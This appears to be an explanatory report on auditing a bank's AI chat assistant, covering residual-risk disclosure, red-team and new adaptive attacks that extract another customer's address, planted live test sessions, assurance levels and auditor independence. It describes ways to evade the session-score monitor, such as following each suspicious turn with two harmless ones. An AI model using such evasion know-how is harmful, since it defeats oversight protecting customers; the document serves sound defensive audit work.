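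The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The cybersecurity test involved breaking into networks, so it doesn't change the bank's 10% figure for address disclosure. But if the bank assumed that only skilled people could mount a long, adaptive attack on its assistant, it should now reconsider that assumption.

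The expiry date prompts a new decision even when nobody has noticed a change. Three months seems reasonable for the bank, because it matches the quarterly testing in AIUC-1 and new models arrive at least that often. If an acceptance expires without a new decision, the assistant should automatically lose access to the affected tool, so that missing the date has a consequence.

### What the bank can publish

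Customers have an interest in knowing how well the assistant protects them, and other banks could learn from its results. But publishing a full residual-risk statement would also help attackers. According to the bank's specification, its session score never raises an alarm if two harmless turns follow each suspicious one. An auditor needs that information, but on a public website it would show attackers how to avoid the alarm.

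OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal safeguards report and leaves out details that could help attackers. AIUC similarly recommends adapting the evidence to its readers while keeping the same underlying records. The bank could divide its statement like this:

| Information | Public | Auditor and risk owner |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack, number of sessions and attempt budget | Yes | Yes |
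| Success rates and undetected successes | Yes, after the fix | Yes, immediately |
| Untested areas | In general terms | Full coverage matrix |
| Thresholds, formula and slowest detectable attack | No | Yes |
| Transcripts of successful attacks | No | Supervised access |
| Who accepted the risk | Role | Name |

Secrecy about general methods protects the bank very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. An attacker can also think of splitting up a question without the bank's help. Secrecy is more useful for the bank's own thresholds and transcripts of successful attacks, which would save an attacker hours of work.

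Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well here than for software flaws, where it is common practice. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, but the bank's disclosure alarm still let 3% of new attacks through. Even after the fix, the bank should therefore describe the attack type and the rate at which attacks still get through, but withhold the wording that worked.

Untested areas are the most awkward to disclose. If the bank said that it had never run adaptive attacks in Polish, attackers would know which language to use, but leaving this out would lead readers to assume that the results covered Polish. Once the bank has removed the address and card tools from Polish conversations, it can publish the gap and the restriction together.

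The public summary must not make the guardrails look stronger than the full statement does. For example, the bank could truthfully publish its earlier result of no successful attacks in 260 attempts and omit the later 50 successes in 500. An auditor who has read both can catch this, so the bank should ask the auditor to confirm in writing that the summary is consistent with the full statement.

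## How an auditor tests the evidence

Somebody has to check that the bank's full statement is true before an auditor can confirm that the public summary matches it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes two ways to do this check in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods and following the reasoning from results to conclusions. In a *robustness* assessment, the assessor applies different methods, including new attacks.

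The bank needs an auditor to confirm its work and also to attack the assistant independently. An auditor who only confirmed the work would be relying on the bank's choice of attacks. Attacking the assistant wouldn't, by itself, show whether the guardrails had run in November.

### Agreeing on the claims

Suppose the bank wants assurance on two claims. The *tools claim* is that in November 2026, under version 4 of the session policy, the assistant ran no tool in any session after the score reached 1. The *address claim* is that at most 12.5% of aggregation attacks obtain another customer's address, in English sessions of up to 60 turns under configuration C-41.

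Before anyone sees the results, the auditor and the bank should write down which records and tests will settle each claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend such *pre-registration* because people who already know the results may adjust the criteria to fit them.

A narrow scope can make a true claim misleading. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from one part of it. The bank might submit only its website assistant for audit while the version in its mobile app runs with looser settings. The auditor should ask for a list of every channel, configuration and tool before agreeing to the scope, and keep the right to widen it later.

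Agreeing on the claims sets the scope of the audit but provides no evidence about the guardrails. The bank fails this stage if it makes a claim that no record could contradict, or if it excludes a channel without giving a reason.

### One session, then the specification

The auditor next follows one session from the customer's first message to the reviewer's decision, sitting beside the people who run each stage. The auditor should choose the session, since the bank would naturally offer one that went well. Session 7F3A is a good candidate because its score reached 1.05 and it went through every control.

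Staff can now explain that the assistant asked for only one identity check because the bank meant it to last for the whole session. The auditor may also see things that the logs don't record. For example, the reviewer's screen may open at the latest message, and the reviewer may close the case in 40 seconds without scrolling up. The reviewer has then acted on a score for the whole conversation after reading only one message.

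An auditor can use a walk-through to confirm that each control exists and see how people use it, but one session isn't enough to establish that the controls worked all month. The bank fails if a stage leaves no record, or if staff do something different from what the documents describe.

The auditor next tests the scoring specification. The auditor can ask a programmer who has never seen the bank's code to write a scoring program from the specification, then run both programs on the same few hundred sessions. The auditor also compares the specified thresholds with the live system's change history and checks who approved each change. This can establish that the design is sound and that the software follows it. It would count as a failure if the two programs gave different results, if a threshold was unapproved, or if there was an undisclosed type of attack that the score can't detect.

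The bank fails the threshold check because its policy sets the alarm at 1, but configuration C-42, which served 8% of November's sessions, set it at 1.2. The auditor can measure the consequences in every session instead of a sample, because a computer can compare the score log with the core banking system's log. If 290 sessions reached a score of 1 and the assistant ran a tool afterwards in three of them, all under C-42, those three sessions would contradict the claim about tools.

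### Old tests and new attacks

To check the address claim, the auditor can start with the saved transcripts of the bank's 500 test attacks, 50 of which succeeded. The auditor might reread all 50 successes and a random sample of 100 of the 450 failures. If five of those 100 turn out to be successes, about 22 of the 450 probably were. The success rate would then be about 14.5%, above the bank's upper bound.

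The auditor can also repeat some of the attacks on a copy of the assistant. The results will differ a little because the model's replies vary, so between about 4 and 16 successes in 100 repeated attacks would be compatible with the bank's 10%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often exposes programming errors, biased scoring, and results that depend on small changes in wording or settings.

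Repeating tests can establish that the bank counted correctly and that its result wasn't a fluke. The bank fails if transcripts are missing, if a second judge's verdicts change the rate substantially, or if the repeated attacks succeed far more often than the originals.

Even correctly counted results are weak evidence if the bank tried only the attacks its engineers had in mind when they built the guardrail. The auditor therefore writes new attacks, with new fictional customers, and keeps them from the bank until testing ends. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, and they want the company to promise not to keep or train on the test material. They also suggest adding *canary data*, distinctive text that can later show whether a model has trained on the tests. The bank's provider receives the same prompts, so the promise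 has to cover the provider too.

Suppose 14 of the auditor's 100 new attacks obtain an address. The difference from the bank's 10% could be due to chance, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate of the auditor's attacks is about 21%, and the bank should report that figure next to its own.

New attacks can show whether the assistant resists attackers the bank didn't choose. The assistant fails the test if the attacks' success rate is clearly above the claimed limit. If an attack succeeds in a cell the bank had marked as untested, such as a payment reference over several sessions, it doesn't contradict any claim, but the bank has to add it to the residual-risk statement. If every attack fails, the strength of that result depends on how good the testers were, so the auditor should report their methods and how many hours they spent.

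### Tests in the live service

A copy of the assistant may differ from the one customers use, and no employee has to respond to its alarms. The auditor can plant test sessions in the live service if a named executive approves the plan in writing and the provider's terms allow it. The accounts must belong to fictional customers, and safeguards must prevent any real card or letter from going out. One or two people at the bank should know the schedule so that they can stop a test that goes wrong, but the reviewers shouldn't know it.

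Suppose the auditor plants 40 sessions designed to reach scores between 1.0 and 1.2. If C-42 still serves 8% of sessions, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 40 will run under it and keep its tools. The auditor could find C-42 this way even if the bank had left it off the list of configurations. The auditor can also use these sessions to measure how long alarms wait and how often reviewers dismiss a real attack. Forty sessions would add about 14% to a month's 290 alarms, so the auditor should spread them out.

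Planted sessions can show that the whole chain, from the score to the reviewer, worked on the days tested. The bank fails the test if an expected alarm doesn't sound, if a tool runs after the alarm, or if nobody reads the conversation within the promised time.

The auditor looks for real attacks that the guardrail missed by sampling sessions that raised no alarm. Random sampling alone would take far too long, so the auditor first searches for sessions that mention another customer. Suppose the guardrail missed ten attacks, and the search returns 2,000 sessions, including eight of the ten. Reading 600 of these sessions at random takes about 100 hours and gives a 94% chance of finding at least one attack. The auditor should also read a smaller random sample of the other sessions, because the search can miss kinds of harm that nobody anticipated.

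This step can give a rough estimate of how many attacks the guardrail misses. The bank admits that its score misses 9.2% of attacks, or about nine a month, so one missed attack isn't a failure. But 12 missed attacks among the 600 would imply about 40 among the 2,000. Either the score misses a far larger share of attacks than the bank believes, or far more customers are hostile than it believes, and in both cases the residual-risk entry would be wrong.

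### From findings to fixes

Gomez and colleagues offer a useful table for the last step, which is to trace what the bank did about the problems it found. They list evidence that an internal auditor at an AI developer might need for reasonable assurance, from governance to monitoring after release, and match each item with an example test. Many of the tests check whether a document ever changed a decision. The bank can ignore most of the items on training data and model development, because only its provider has that evidence. Others adapt well:

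| Evidence | Test for a developer | Version for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find a case in which it stopped or changed a deployment | Find a failed test that delayed a release of the assistant |
| Risk limits | Compare deployment decisions with the stated limits | Compare the accepted 10% success rate with the limit set before testing |
| Board and committee minutes | Check whether a deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Check whether anyone objected to C-42 |
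| Red-team reports | Check that fixes address causes and not just specific prompts | Try the address attack with new wording |
| Production logs | Investigate attacks that the system detected and blocked | Read sessions in which an alarm stopped an address change |

The bank's fix for finding F-12, the 50 successful address attacks, isn't due until 15 January. Until then, the executive has accepted the risk on the condition that staff review every session that mentions another customer, and the auditor can test only this condition in December. At 2,000 such sessions a month, staff must review about 67 a day, which takes 11 hours. If 660 of these sessions took place in the first ten days and staff reviewed only 410, the condition has not been met and nobody has accepted the risk the bank is now running.

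An auditor can use tracing to establish whether the bank acts on what it learns. The bank fails if it breaks a condition, or if it closes a finding after rerunning only the old attacks.

### The paperwork objection

Critics often object that audits reward companies for producing documents. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI audit standards are insufficient and can be "actively harmful". A certificate could do harm at the bank if employees took it as a reason not to question the assistant.

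Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017, causing a large data breach. Brundage and colleagues raise the related problem of Goodhart's law, which is that once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure instead of what it was meant to track. For example, if auditors counted test transcripts, the bank would produce more of them.

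A well-organised bank with a poor guardrail could still do much of the work described above well. It could agree on clear claims, keep an accurate specification and close its findings on time. But it couldn't prepare documents for an attack it had never seen, a planted session or a random sample of its own conversations. An auditor who is short of time should therefore keep those three tests and cut the document review.

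The auditor should change the attacks in these tests each year, because the tests lose value once the bank learns what to expect. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, which would discourage auditors from writing reports without doing the work.

### Levels of assurance

How many of these tests an auditor can run depends on time, money and access. Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly by what an audit could still miss:

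| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with one system and some internal documents | Obvious gaps in documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of interviews, internal records and repeated tests | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
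| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with access to everything | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Completely new ways to evade verification | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates for companies that develop frontier models. An audit of one assistant with a few tools should cost much less, but it might still be too expensive for a small deployer.

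Together, the tests above come closest to AAL-2. An AAL-1 budget would probably cover the scope, the walk-through and some new attacks. The auditor could then conclude that three weeks of testing had revealed no serious weakness, but not that the guardrails ran as specified all month. At either level, the auditor might miss an employee who falsified records.

The bank could also buy different levels of assurance for different claims. The tools claim suits a higher level because the auditor can settle it from the logs. The address claim depends on how skilled the attackers are, so more months of document review would add little.

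These frameworks were written with frontier developers in mind, so they need some adaptation. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly leaves out regulatory compliance and broader auditing. Its distinction between confirmation and robustness works just as well for a bank, as do the control tests of Gomez and colleagues, but the parts about model weights, computing power and catastrophic capabilities mostly don't apply.

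In some ways the bank is easier to audit than a developer, because its worst harms are specific and an auditor can check, for example, whether an address changed. But the bank can't let the auditor inspect the model it rents, so the auditor has to list that model among the things the bank takes on trust.

### What the auditor has to see

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends prompts, observes the outputs and reads basic documentation. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the system's standing instructions and detailed test results. *White-box* access covers everything, including the model's weights and full configuration. The study, which Google supported, is about closed frontier models, not applications built on them. At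 the bank, an auditor can have white-box access to the guardrails but usually only black-box access to the model.

Black-box testing is enough to prove a weakness. If the auditor extracts a stranger's address through the ordinary chat window, internal documents can't disprove the weakness. A failed attack is much less informative, because the model may have refused, the filter may have blocked a message, or the attacker may have been clumsy. The auditor also can't tell from outside whether a silent alert reached the staff.

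The auditor must see the thresholds whenever a claim depends on a score. Nobody could have found the problem with C-42 without them. The auditor also needs transcripts when a dispute is about judgement, such as whether a test attack succeeded, whether an unflagged conversation was harmful, or whether a reviewer was right to dismiss an alarm.

Both kinds of material need protection. Gomez and colleagues recommend *tiered access*, in which general auditors read policies and minutes while a few technical specialists examine the most sensitive material in a clean room. The company can also limit how long the specialists have access and how much they can retrieve. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked under such a limit when it examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. The bank's specialists might have two weeks to read 600 transcripts.

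Hurel and colleagues include accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends among the risks of outside evaluation. The bank should therefore close the auditor's accounts on a fixed date. The auditor's notes need protection too, because they describe the attacks that the session score can't detect.

Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they treat the refusal as evidence against the company. They also want a fair process for settling disagreements. For instance, the bank might have a legal duty to withhold some conversations. In that case, the auditor could accept a supervised reading or a different sample.

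### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough if future work depends on it. They recommend disclosing financial ties, separating audits from consulting, and limiting how much of an audit firm's revenue comes from one client. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. At the bank, the board's audit committee should appoint the auditor, because the head of retail banking has already accepted the risk that the audit will examine.

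Under AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the outside auditors' material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first authorised auditor. BSI also audits operational controls under the scheme, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. According to Sensiba, auditors have to review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate, but a buyer can't tell from that number alone how many of the tests were long conversations.

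Zeltser identifies several conflicts of interest. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who thinks this creates a conflict at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them.

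Externally accredited certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A separate standard for these bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, includes rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest (ISO, 2025).

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argued that insurers don't want lax standards, because they pay when something goes wrong, or needlessly strict ones, because nobody would buy the insurance. The host disclosed an investment in AIUC.

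The strength of that reply depends on who bears the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that a partner company issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC would earn commission, part of which may depend on losses. If so, it has less to lose than an insurer that risks its own capital. Mindgard sells AI security testing and is a secondhand source, so a buyer should ask AIUC.

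AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that frontier developers shouldn't choose their own safety auditors and that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind risk assessments. But an insurer would care mainly about harms that lead to claims. A leaked address, for example, could put someone in danger without costing the insurer much.

AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". A company that picks a lenient auditor still faces AIUC's technical tests, but AIUC has an interest in both strict tests and more certificates. The bank could use an AIUC-1 certificate as supporting evidence and have a tester with no stake in the certificate run the new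 attacks.

### Grading the failures

Gomez and colleagues rate their sample finding "medium" but don't define a full scale for findings. The bank's auditor could use one based on how much of the service is affected and whether another control limits the harm:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The document is wrong, but the control did its job | The specification doesn't say that one identity check lasts all session | None |
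| Medium | A control is weak, but another limits the harm | Reviewers read only the latest message, after the assistant has lost its tools | The auditor reports it with a deadline |
| High | A claim is false for part of the service, or the bank broke a condition of accepting a risk | C-42's threshold; 250 sessions without the required review | An exception |
| Critical | A claim is false for most of the service, or someone falsified evidence | The scorer fails for weeks while the tools stay on | An adverse conclusion |

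The auditor also has to consider how weaknesses combine. If the reviewer reads only the latest message, the problem is of medium severity when an alarm has already removed the tools. Under the interim condition for F-12, the severity rises to high because the reviewer may be the only protection against an aggregation attack, which no single message would reveal.

### Wording the conclusion

AIUC recommends that an assurance conclusion identify the system, the evidence, the findings and limitations, the remaining risks, the person responsible for the decision and the changes that require a new assessment. For the bank, an auditor could write:

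> We examined the claim that the bank's chat assistant ran no tool after the session score reached 1 in any session from 1 to 30 November 2026, and we obtained reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects, except for sessions under configuration C-42, which served 8,000 of 100,000 sessions with an alarm threshold of 1.2 instead of 1. In three of those 8,000 sessions, the assistant ran a tool after the score had reached 1. We also tested whether a logged-in customer could obtain another customer's address, using English sessions of up to 60 turns under configuration C-41. Our attacks succeeded in 14 of 100 sessions, and the bank's own attacks in 50 of 500. We give no opinion on how often other attacks would succeed. A. Nowak accepted this risk on 4 December on the condition that staff review every session that mentions another customer, but in the first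 ten days they reviewed 410 of 660. The bank should meet the condition or restrict the assistant until it has fixed finding F-12. We did not test adaptive attacks in Polish or attacks spread over several sessions, and we did not examine the provider's model. Our conclusion does not guarantee that the assistant is safe, and the bank needs a new assessment if it changes the model, instructions, tools, memory, scoring rules or session boundary.

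Auditors call this a *qualified* conclusion because the claim holds apart from a stated exception. If C-42 had served most customers, the auditor would have to give an adverse conclusion. If a software fault had destroyed the November logs, the auditor would have to decline to give an opinion on the tools claim.
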